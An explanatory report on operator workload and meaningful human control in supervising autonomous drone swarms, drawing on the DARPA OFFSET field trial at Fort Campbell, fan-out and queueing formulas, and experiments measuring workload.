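# Operator workload and meaningful human control in the supervision of autonomous drone swarms

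## What does supervising a drone swarm involve?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that receive their tasks as a group and coordinate among themselves, so nobody has to fly each one by hand. The operator, the person in charge during a mission, tells the swarm what to achieve, watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe a US military trial in which one person directed about 100 flying and driving robots. They expect similar swarms to inspect infrastructure, track wildfires and deliver goods. Giving one person so many machines raises questions about how much they can follow at once, how much real control they keep and whether it is fair to hold them accountable for a mistake.

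### Swarms and other groups of drones

Experts disagree about how many drones make a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that some would accept two and others want at least forty. Its working definition gives no number and requires only that the robots "coordinate their actions to work collectively towards the execution of a goal". *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, sets the minimum at three and requires all the units to be under one command.

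*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drones in disaster response, uses a stricter definition that requires decentralised coordination, in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules that together produce complex group behaviour. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that no general method links the individual rules to the behaviour of the group. An operator could therefore know every rule and still fail to predict what the swarm will do.

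The number of drones flying together doesn't determine whether they are an autonomous swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded all of them.

Operation Spider's Web differed from swarm supervision because each pilot had only one drone to follow. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases. Volodymyr Zelensky, in his address *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), counted 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators". The pilots controlled them through Russian mobile phone networks while autopilot software kept each drone steady despite signal delays, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped the pilots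 find weak points on the aircraft, though nobody has confirmed this publicly. *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, treats the raid as a feat of coordination rather than machine autonomy.

A much smaller Ukrainian operation comes closer to a swarm. An officer quoted in To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* described a reconnaissance drone working with two bombers against a trench. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage once they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones decide which bomber releases its load and when. The mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator, and the officer said it would otherwise need nine people. Even with only three drones, the operator leaves the release decision to them, whereas the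 Spider's Web pilots, as far as anyone has confirmed, made it themselves.

### One mission from the operator's seat

The trial that Adams and colleagues describe took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was part of OFFSET, a programme on urban drone swarms run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The operator, called the swarm commander, sat in a cinder-block room wearing a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of the swarm. On the main test days the commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus at least a few dozen simulated ones. Printed markers represented enemies, explosives and civilians. The two people who served as commander had helped to develop the system, so although the account is a good guide to how the job works, it is a less reliable guide to how a newcomer would find it.

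Before launch, people decide which buildings to search, in what order, and what should happen if the search finds something. Software simulates the plan so that they can refine it, and once the vehicles are switched on, it assigns them roles. The plan consists of "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Switches called "signals" hold back groups of tactics until the commander releases them.

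To start the mission, the commander loads the plan and triggers either a few signals or the whole plan. The commander can then add further tactics by hand, either naming particular vehicles or naming only the building and letting a central program, the dispatcher, pick nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. Naming the vehicles gives more control but takes longer. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built the other large OFFSET swarm, describe in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) how the software carries out one such command, an "overhead scan". It divides an area into regions and sends several drones to them, and each drone then works out its own position, path and way around obstacles. With commands at that level, one of their users controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

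During the mission, the machines report their positions and sightings, which the interface shows as icons on a three-dimensional map, with spoken alerts. The commander mostly watches groups, but can point at a single drone to check its battery, radio link, route and current task. The Fort Campbell missions involved too many objects to display at once, so the commander could hide whole classes of them. More generally, Longo points out that information is filtered, merged, scored and prioritised before an operator sees it. The software may rank a drone as unimportant when it needs a closer look.

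Preset rules handle many exceptions without a decision from the commander. When a battery runs low, another drone can take over the task. A drone that a simulated enemy has "neutralised" flies home, and a ground vehicle in the same state drives to a medic if the swarm has located one. Radio contact also comes and goes, because the network needs a clear line of sight between vehicle and base station. The commander deals with whatever the rules do not cover, such as a failed survey or a new sighting that makes the plan obsolete.

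The commander authorises actions at a fairly high level. Once the search has produced enough information, the commander sends vehicles to a target's suspected hiding place, and later releases the phase that neutralises it. Within a phase, a vehicle that recognises a marker can respond without a new order. In the Ukrainian trench attack, too, a human gave one command to engage, and the machines chose which drone would bomb and when. What such a command authorises depends on the swarm's design. The Lieber Institute article distinguishes swarms in which every drone must meet its own targeting threshold, swarms that succeed if enough members get through, and swarms in which a lead drone coordinates and the others follow.

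Ending the mission is largely automatic. When flying drones finish an assignment, they return and land, while ground vehicles wait where they are for another. The commander can cancel a tactic from a list, or order a single vehicle to stop or come back at once.

Even when one person controls the swarm, the mission needs other people. At Fort Campbell, others changed the batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and watched for hazards in the field. Taranta and colleagues settled on five roles: a commander who plans, an operator who directs the swarm, an engineer who looks after the robots' health and the network, a field operations officer, and field support staff. They based this split partly on how much they found one person could handle without being overloaded.

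### Workload, awareness and the loop

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from task load, the amount of work the task requires. Supervising fifty drones is the same task load for a rested expert and a tired beginner, but the beginner's workload is higher. Workload can also depend on what the operator was just doing. In an online experiment reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), people tended to report more workload at a given swarm size if they had just been watching a slightly larger swarm.

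Adams and colleagues divide workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical parts. More total work does not necessarily hurt performance, but two visual tasks will compete with each other.

Operators perform worse when their workload is too high or too low. An overloaded operator receives information faster than they can process it and attends to the wrong things. An underloaded operator becomes less alert, and after half an hour with nothing to do may be slow to notice an important event. Planke and colleagues describe the relation as an inverted U, with performance best somewhere in the middle, so an interface that minimises workload is not necessarily safe. There is also no universal right number of drones per operator. Hunt and colleagues note that fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle at a required standard, varies with the task, the interface and the swarm's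 behaviour.

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. If a drone's icon stops updating, for example, the operator has to notice, work out whether the drone has crashed or passed behind a building, and judge whether it will reappear before its battery runs out. This is harder with a swarm than with a single aircraft because the data come from many viewpoints and several types of sensor. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), a review of 55 articles, lists loss of situation awareness among the main risks for operators, along with fatigue and boredom. Situation awareness is separate from workload, because an operator who feels comfortable can still misunderstand what is happening.

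The level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does without human approval. It can differ between functions of the same swarm. For example, drones may choose their own routes but need permission to use a weapon. Steane and colleagues describe the middle levels as awkward because the operator's role is least clear there.

Permission is what separates the two best-known arrangements. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich define a function as "in the loop" if it cannot proceed without a human decision, and "on the loop" if it can proceed but a human can supervise and change it. On-the-loop supervision then varies by timing:

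- In synchronous supervision, the operator watches constantly and can intervene in real time.
- In asynchronous supervision, the operator reviews the system periodically or after it has acted, and can change only what it does later.
- In anticipatory supervision, the operator sets limits before the system starts to decide.

A single mission can mix all of these. The Fort Campbell commander did some of the supervising in advance through the plan, was in the loop for the start of a gated phase, and was on the loop while the vehicles carried it out. Calling a whole swarm "human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying which function waited for the human.

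Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also argue that central control makes real-time supervision easier, and that in-the-loop control becomes "virtually impossible" in a fully decentralised swarm. They base this on a reading of earlier studies, not on a test with operators, but the difficulty is clear because a swarm with no central decision point has no obvious place to pause for human input. Steane and colleagues warn that operators who spend a long time on the loop are at greater risk of falling out of it, which means they are still at the controls but no longer following events.

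### How researchers measure workload

The standard instrument for measuring workload is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task on six scales after doing it: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It is widely accepted, which makes studies easier to compare, but its results come too late to help anyone during a mission. Memory also distorts the answers, since people give extra weight to the most intense moment and to the end.

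Short ratings during the task avoid the delay. At Fort Campbell, an experimenter asked the commander for scores from 1 to 7 about every ten minutes, and shortened each question to a name and a single word such as "cognitive". Such ratings show how workload rises and falls within a shift. But each question takes some attention away from the drones, so researchers cannot ask very often.

Another approach is to give the operator a small second task, such as pressing a button in response to a tone. As the main job takes up more of the operator's capacity, performance on the second task drops. Researchers can therefore measure behaviour instead of relying on opinion, and they can do so frequently. But Planke and colleagues point out that the extra task interferes with the main one and may be unsuitable for actual operations.

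Physiological signals need no answer from the operator at all, though each has its own way of going wrong:

- Heart rate is easy to record with a strap under the clothes, even on someone wearing a headset. Stress changes it as well as workload.
- Pupil size is something a camera can track without touching the person. Changes in the surrounding light also alter it.
- Brain activity, which electrodes on the scalp pick up as an electroencephalogram (EEG), gives a continuous record closer to the mental work itself. Blinks, movement, heartbeats and electrical interference contaminate it.

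Combining EEG with eye tracking can track an operator's performance somewhat better than either signal alone. Planke and colleagues had five aerospace students supervise several drones in a 30-minute simulated wildfire search that grew steadily harder. The combined measure had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index of task performance, where 1 would be a perfect match. Five students are far too few to set a danger threshold for operators in general, and the researchers say no method yet works for every kind of task.

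Measuring equipment works less well in field conditions. Adams and colleagues fed heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and room noise into an algorithm that estimated workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, with underload at 25 or below and overload at 60 or above. They had trained it on a different job, a laboratory simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, so the team filled the gaps with values drawn from the distribution of its good readings. They could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used a model's average for visual workload. The operator works largely by looking at a map, so the lack of eye-tracking data is a serious gap and makes the overall estimates a rough guide at best.

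These instruments don't measure whether the operator could have stopped a bad decision in time. A swarm is useful because it needs little attention per drone. An operator who split an hour evenly among a hundred drones would have 36 seconds for each, and the dispatcher, the group commands and the automatic return home exist so that most drones need less than that. But when a drone is about to release a bomb, or to mark a collapsed house as empty, it seems that somebody should examine that act and have time to understand and refuse it, which is roughly what people mean by meaningful human control. While the operator does so, the other ninety-nine drones carry on unless they are designed to wait.

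## How is the limit on drones per operator calculated?

The number of drones one person can handle depends on how much attention each drone requires. Researchers usually start with a formula from the early 2000s that has two inputs, neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

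### The basic formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. The robot works alone for its neglect time, then receives help for its interaction time, and the cycle repeats. The share is therefore:

attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

If each robot takes a seventh of the operator's time, the operator can handle seven of them. Fan-out is one divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to:

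fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can search alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reaches the same result by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. If the first drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 20 seconds, the operator can help six others before the first needs attention again. The "plus one" is that first drone. For a team of different robots, the paper checks whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. If one drone needs help every minute and the others take 80 seconds in total, the operator cannot manage the whole team, even if the others can fly alone for much longer.

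Both inputs depend on what counts as acceptable performance. A stricter standard or a more cluttered environment shortens neglect time and so lowers fan-out. The operator's trust matters too, because people intervene sooner with a robot they distrust. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, since it takes longer to reach its next obstacle. This raises fan-out, but each robot gets less done.

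Crandall and colleagues derive the formula for identical robots that are independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job and one robot's performance does not affect another's. Swarms violate both conditions by design. This can help the operator, as when a drone takes over from a neighbour with a low battery, or hinder them, as when one stopped drone blocks the route of several others.

### Adding the time drones spend waiting

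An operator reaches the basic fan-out only by turning to each drone at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, allow for delays by adding waiting time to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds before the operator starts helping it, fan-out becomes 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4. The limit falls from seven to four even though the drones are just as capable and the operator works just as fast.

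A drone may wait for help because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed the problem. Quicker interactions or fewer drones will shorten the first kind of wait. An operator who has missed a problem may already have plenty of spare time, so a clearer alarm would help more.

Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Twelve people, mostly officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four drones in two 30-minute missions. Drones that queued waited 35 seconds on average. Drones whose problem the operator had missed waited 264 seconds on average, though individual waits varied enormously. Some people forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger area. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting in the quieter missions and 72% in the busier ones.

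The researchers inferred that an operator had missed a problem when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing else. An operator silently working out what to do could have looked the same, so the figures may overstate the lapses, although the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large.

Counting the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier missions, depending on which of four versions of the planning software people used. The reduction was smallest with the version that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

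The revised formula is also rather crude, because it counts a drone's time in the queue as time lost to the operator, who is in fact helping another drone. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles someone could control.

### The operator as a server in a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of checkouts and call centres, deals with simultaneous requests more directly. The operator is the server and the drones' requests for help are the customers. Utilisation is the fraction of time the operator is busy:

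utilisation = arrival rate × service time

In the example, a drone that never waits sends a request for help every 140 seconds. Seven such drones produce a request every 20 seconds, and each request takes 20 seconds to handle, so utilisation is 1. The basic fan-out is therefore the number of drones at which the operator has no spare time.

That could work if the drones asked for help in strict rotation. Real requests bunch together and then leave gaps, and the operator cannot save up the idle time from a gap to use on the next bunch. As utilisation approaches 1, there are fewer gaps in which to clear a backlog, so one bunch runs into the next. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and interactions of varying length, the average wait is:

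waiting time = service time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With interactions that average 20 seconds, this gives:

| Utilisation | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds |
| 70% | 47 seconds |
| 80% | 80 seconds |
| 90% | 180 seconds |
| 95% | 380 seconds |

These figures are too pessimistic for a small fleet, because a drone that is already waiting cannot join the queue a second time. In the version of the model for a fixed number of machines, the average wait still grows much faster than the fleet, from about 11 seconds with four of the example's drones to 32 seconds with seven and 69 seconds with ten.

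By a common rule of thumb, performance falls once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell call the decline significant and cite three earlier works, including a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain of people supervising Tomahawk missiles. Cummings and Mitchell did not test the threshold in their own experiment. In the queueing formula, waits rise smoothly through 70%, where they are already more than twice the interaction time. The figure seems reasonable as a planning margin, but the evidence does not show a sharp boundary that holds for every operator. In the example, 70% of seven drones is 4.9, so the operator could supervise four with a little time to spare.

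In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated a fan-out for operators supervising simulated drones that inspected buildings in a city centre. They used a variant of the formula in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, dividing the average interval between a drone's requests by the average interaction time. Each drone would make a request about every 263 seconds and the average interaction would take about 25 seconds, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. To test fleets on either side of that figure, they had six experienced pilots handle 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each.

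Output per drone barely changed between five and ten drones, at 39.6 and 38.2 inspection points, but dropped to 32.1 with fifteen, which fits the prediction quite well. The pilots' knowledge of what their drones were doing declined earlier, from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This decline is not surprising, because the researchers' timings imply a utilisation of about 94% with ten drones. One pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

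The pilots may not be the only cause of the drop in output at 15 drones. At 32.1 points each, the 15 drones had covered about 480 of the 532 points available, so little of the building was left to inspect. Olsen and Goodrich call it task saturation when extra robots stop helping because the task, rather than the operator, limits output.

### How effort grows with the size of the group

The calculation so far treats interaction time as fixed, but whether it stays fixed as drones are added depends on the kind of command. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, by Sycara and Lewis, classifies tasks by how complex they are to control. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues, discusses the same classes. The classes are written in notation from computer science, with *n* as the number of robots.

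The operator's effort is constant, written O(1), regardless of the number of drones when one command addresses the whole group. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface of this kind, built for DARPA's OFFSET programme. The operator paints areas to explore in blue and areas to avoid in green on a touchscreen map. Every robot receives the same drawing and plans its own path, accounting for where the others have been. The operator draws the same picture for five robots as for fifty, the largest number the team simulated. If some robots fail, the rest continue with the same instructions.

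When robots work independently and each needs individual attention, the operator's effort is proportional to their number, or O(*n*). The fan-out formula describes this case.

An operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>*n*), when the operator has to coordinate them. For example, if any two drones could collide and the operator has to keep them apart by hand, the operator has 6 pairs to watch with four drones and 28 with eight.

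Even independent drones can come to behave like this last class. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. The first two steps take longer as the group grows, because the operator has more robots to search through and more situations to keep in mind. They suspect that the effort of understanding each new situation limits fan-out more than anything else. Interaction time therefore depends partly on the number of drones, which is what the formula is meant to predict, so a limit calculated from measurements with one drone will probably be too high for an operator supervising ten.

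A single swarm mission can involve all three kinds of effort. Searching a district may take one command, but diagnosing three faulty drones takes three separate investigations. Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need access to individual drones for this purpose, even when a summary display hides them. Group commands made it possible for one person to direct about 100 vehicles at Fort Campbell.

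The idea of neglect time also does not always fit swarms. Sycara (2016) reports that delaying a command sometimes improves a swarm's performance, an effect called neglect benevolence. For example, a group that is still settling into formation may do better if the operator lets it finish before sending another order. Attending to such a swarm as often as possible could therefore reduce its performance.

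### Where the figure of four drones comes from

Writers on drone swarms often repeat that one person can actively control about four drones. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) gives four as the most an operator can control without excessive waits or a loss of situation awareness. It cites *A Meta-Analysis of Human-System Interfaces in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Swarm Management* (Hocraffer and Nam, 2017) for the number, which is a review of earlier research on interfaces.

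The number probably goes back to earlier experiments compared in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). The paper lists the largest number of vehicles that an operator handled effectively in each experiment, which ranged from 1 to 12. The results clustered at four or five when software helped with navigation but needed the operator's approval for mission decisions. Results of 8 to 12 came from systems with more automation. The result of 12 was for Tomahawk missiles, which fly fast and do not come back, so the operator has little to do except choose their goals.

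The fours in that cluster came from two sets of experiments. Ruff and colleagues gave their operators at most four drones, so they could not have found a higher limit. Dunlap's team tried four, six and eight combat drones and settled on four for its final design, partly because operators were approving the software's proposals almost automatically. All of the experiments took place in simulators, and most relied on an expert's judgement that performance was good enough. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming a specific maximum for any level of automation, but later sources that repeat the figure of four have mostly left out that caveat.

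In a simulation, Hartzler and colleagues had 28 participants plot routes for either four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Participants did worse in the missions with eight drones, but those missions also covered nearly twice the area. The larger job was harder, but the experiment does not establish how many drones would have been too many.

Studies also define "control" differently. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study of automated road vehicles, reports earlier estimates from 2 to 12 and attributes much of the spread to researchers not distinguishing watching from intervening. In its experiment, 24 people watched three to nine simulated vehicles and passed any problem to someone else. They monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling for manual control when the vehicle did not need it. Fan-out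 gives only an upper limit, so it cannot predict that an operator will do worse with too few vehicles. Although the result comes from road vehicles rather than drones, it is another reason to distrust any number quoted without the task that produced it.

### What the formulas leave out

Crandall (2009) calls neglect time and interaction time valuable but not rich enough on their own. One problem is that averages do not account for failures with a common cause. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation for all seven drones in the example at the same time, the operator reaches the first immediately and the last after two minutes, even if the rest of the day has been quiet. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which estimates the workload of supervising robots as they learn manual tasks, notes the same limitation in its own estimate. Ten of its robots would occupy one person for between 9% and 31% of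 the time, depending on the task, but that average does not limit how many alerts arrive together or how long a robot waits.

The time an operator needs to reorient after switching between drones is hard to measure. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what has happened to it. Cummings and Mitchell could record which drone a person had selected, but not when the person understood its situation. If a researcher starts timing too late and misses ten seconds of reorientation per interaction, the calculated fan-out in the example is seven when the true value is five.

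The formulas also use the same interaction time for a whole shift, although tired people take longer and miss more. Sessions of seven or thirty minutes provide little evidence about how operators perform in the sixth hour of a search. The formulas also do not account for how a recent change in swarm size can affect workload.

The most serious omission from the calculation is the quality of the operator's decisions. An interaction ends when the drone is performing acceptably again, and a quick approval usually gets it moving sooner than a careful check. If the operator in the example approved every request after two seconds without reading any of them, the interaction time would be two seconds and the fan-out would be 61.

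## What have experiments and field trials found about workload?

In a field trial of a military swarm and a realistic simulation of a delivery fleet, trained operators mostly stayed within a normal workload range while supervising dozens of vehicles. The military operators were sometimes overloaded, usually because something had gone wrong or because they had to handle vehicles one by one. These results give less support than one might expect to the fan-out formulas, which imply that every extra drone adds to the operator's work.

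### The Fort Campbell measurements

The most detailed field evidence comes from the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two swarm commanders as they directed real and simulated vehicles through a virtual-reality headset. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week.

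The workload algorithm combined all five components into one score every five seconds. Twelve shifts produced 12,181 usable scores, or about 17 hours' worth. Only 377 scores, or roughly 31 minutes' worth, indicated overload, and none indicated underload.

Adams and colleagues give the overload share as 3.2%, but 377 out of 12,181 is 3.1%. They seem to have divided by the 11,804 normal scores instead of the total. The difference is trivial, but they also write in the abstract that the commanders' workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", which is harder to reconcile with such a low share.

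Both statements can be true, because the percentage measures time in overload and the abstract refers to crossings into the overload range. Scores reached that range in eight of the twelve shifts and often dropped back quickly. Overload scores were also clustered, which the overall percentage doesn't show. In the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November, about 16% of scores indicated overload, five times the average for the exercise. These clusters matter more than the average for an operator who may have to stop a bad decision, because low workload later in the shift doesn't help with a decision that comes during a busy period.

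The size of the swarm does not explain when the clusters occurred. The following shifts include the smallest and largest swarms:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Share of scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 pm | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 4.30 pm | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 14 November | Up to 93 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
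| 17 November, noon | Between 30 and 125, in changing mixtures | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 2 pm | 31 real | 0% |
| 18 November, 10 am | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 1.30 pm | 140 real and 50 simulated, shared by two commanders | 0% for the one commander measured |

The highest share of overload came from a swarm of only 26 vehicles, all simulated, on a day when rain had forced the team into a hotel conference room. The team had no speech recordings from that day and used values from a model instead. With the largest swarm, the commander who was measured showed no overload. Comparisons between single shifts are rough because the commanders took turns and the missions differed. The two shifts with 26 vehicles, for instance, had different commanders. Even so, the figures show little if any sign that overload rose with the number of vehicles.

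### What pushed the commanders into overload

Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles by hand, rather than letting the software choose, added to their workload. In one of the first shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the software assigned both kinds indiscriminately, so one commander had to search the launch area for simulated drones and avoid selecting any real ones. A mistake could have endangered the safety staff nearby. The commander described feeling "red lined" when this kind of work went on without a break. Picking vehicles by hand also left no attention for the wider mission.

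Positioning vehicles could be just as slow. Some markers responded only to a vehicle within a short distance, and some needed several vehicles there at once. The commander then had to place waypoints within about two feet of the expected spot, allow for map errors, and guess which route the software would choose.

On 16 November, blocked vehicles caused much of the trouble. Visitors were watching, so the team launched everything at once and tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving, but many got in each other's way. Commanders usually waited for the vehicles to clear the blockages themselves, but with an audience present the commander stepped in earlier and issued new tactics. The highest workload score of the whole exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes into the shift, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck and whether the returning ones had finished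 their tasks or met a simulated enemy. The shift's longest overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, coincided with a similar attempt to establish which vehicles were still active.

The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing, so the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The commander kept creating tactics and trying to issue them while the faults continued. Later in the same shift, strong winds seem to have brought down several older drones. Teammates asked the commander to call the others back, but the commander could not do so until position data returned. In another case of network delay, which one commander recalled as "flying blind," the map ran at least half a minute behind the real vehicles.

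Talking with colleagues also added work. One commander complained about a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and handing out new tasks. When the two commanders shared the swarm on the last day, one felt that sharing lowered their workload, but the other felt that it raised theirs because they had to explain what they were doing and work out which of them had caused an event near the boundary between their areas.

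Starting a prepared plan took little effort by comparison, though it made one commander anxious because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. The commanders could not easily change the plan during the mission, so they responded to new information by writing new tactics. Replanning therefore took much more effort when the commander had to allocate the vehicles than when the software could do it.

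### How far the Fort Campbell result goes

The overload scores are not entirely reliable, both because of the missing eye-tracking data and because the algorithm had trouble distinguishing stress from physical effort, since both raise heart and breathing rates. During the long overload on 16 November, it estimated physical workload at 62.8 for a commander who the researchers knew was not moving enough to justify that figure. Some of the overload on the visitors' day was therefore probably stress.

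The commanders' own ratings were lower, averaging 33 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 47 for the algorithm. The commander with 263 of the 377 overload scores said afterwards that overload had never affected their performance. The algorithm's threshold for overload may have been too low, or people may be poor judges of their own overload. The trial had no independent measure of the quality of the commanders' decisions that could show which explanation is right.

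Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. This seems fair if they mean that an expert can direct about 100 vehicles on a mission of this kind without staying overloaded for long. The trial provides little evidence about newly trained soldiers, because both commanders were developers of the system.

The trial also left out the decisions that make military swarms controversial. Nobody made a lethal decision, and the commander did not have to judge from a blurred image whether someone was carrying a rifle or a shovel, because the vehicles read printed markers and looked up their meaning in a table. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might increase the commander's workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would increase it. Their team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because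 image quality was poor and vehicles kept losing contact. A commander who had to confirm a real target would probably need a feed of this kind.

### A second team with a narrower job for the operator

The other OFFSET team, described by Taranta and colleagues, put one operator in charge of 174 vehicles but narrowed that operator's job by splitting the work among five roles. At Fort Campbell, a separate engineer could take over the kind of status checks that had overloaded the commander on Adams's team.

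Filling the five roles took a team of 13 or 14, including eight or nine field support staff and a visiting network engineer, or about one person for every 13 vehicles. Taranta and colleagues expect to need less field support as the technology matures, because much of it dealt with short-lived batteries, vehicle recovery and safety during tests. Adams's commanders also had teammates who gave them information and sometimes told them which tactics to issue, so for both teams "one person" means one person at the controls.

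The second team's mission was also easier in one respect. Its ground robots could not steer accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team spent most of its time on reconnaissance and rarely reached the later phases of assaulting and securing buildings. In one plan, the operator sent out all the available vehicles with only nine tactics. Hardware errors and gaps in the automation then caused most of the difficulties. When these occurred, the operator had no useful group command to give, and vehicles sat idle.

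Taranta and colleagues say that their operator kept sufficient situation awareness for missions of up to three and a half hours, but they did not measure workload. They proposed a proper user study once the swarm could do more. Until someone runs one, the figure of 174 is better evidence about the control software than about the operator.

### Swarms that grow and shrink

At Fort Campbell the number of working vehicles changed constantly as batteries ran down and simulated enemies disabled them. Hunt and colleagues isolated the effect of such changes in two online studies with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones flocking across a map, and partway through each clip one drone vanished. They then reported which of four colours it had been and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

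In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the swarm grew or shrank by two drones or stayed the same size from one clip to the next. After a small increase, people tended to report the same workload or less than when the swarm had already been that size in the previous clip. Hunt and colleagues call this "easing in". After a small decrease, people reported the same workload or more, which the researchers call "workload residue", meaning that some of the strain of the larger swarm persists after it shrinks. Whether the swarm had grown or shrunk made little difference to how often people named the right colour.

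The second study had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with swarm size changing by up to 16 drones. Changes of four produced broadly the same pattern in workload ratings, though the lingering effect was weaker. With changes of eight or more, both effects faded and accuracy began to change instead, falling after large increases and rising slightly after large decreases.

Hunt and colleagues suggest, rather speculatively, that a large change shocks people into a mental reset. They had predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level for that swarm size, but the gap shrank. They still count the prediction as supported because they think the shock cancels the other two effects. Participants described sudden jumps as surprising and stressful, but the studies did not measure a reset directly.

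After a large increase in swarm size, people made more mistakes than usual for that size without reporting more workload than usual. A control system that relied on operators to say when they were struggling could miss the drop in performance.

The task was very simple. In real supervision, software can usually detect that a drone has disappeared, so an operator would spend more time deciding what to do about it. The participants were online volunteers, not trained operators, and the paper reports averages with error bars but no significance tests. Hunt and colleagues recommend adding drones a few at a time, which seems sensible. They also suggest that designers could use large changes in the number of drones to clear lasting strain. This seems unwise for increases, because people felt no such strain and their accuracy fell.

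### One unreliable drone among four

Reliability can affect workload even if the number of drones stays the same. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, as Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Each pilot monitored four drones, reported any odd behaviour and chose one to strike a ground target. One drone made errors in four of the six scenarios, and all four drones worked properly in the other two.

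The pilots reported significantly more workload for the unreliable drone than for the reliable ones. They always had four drones, so fleet size cannot explain the difference. Presumably, a drone that might be wrong needs more checking, and the checking takes effort even when the drone is right.

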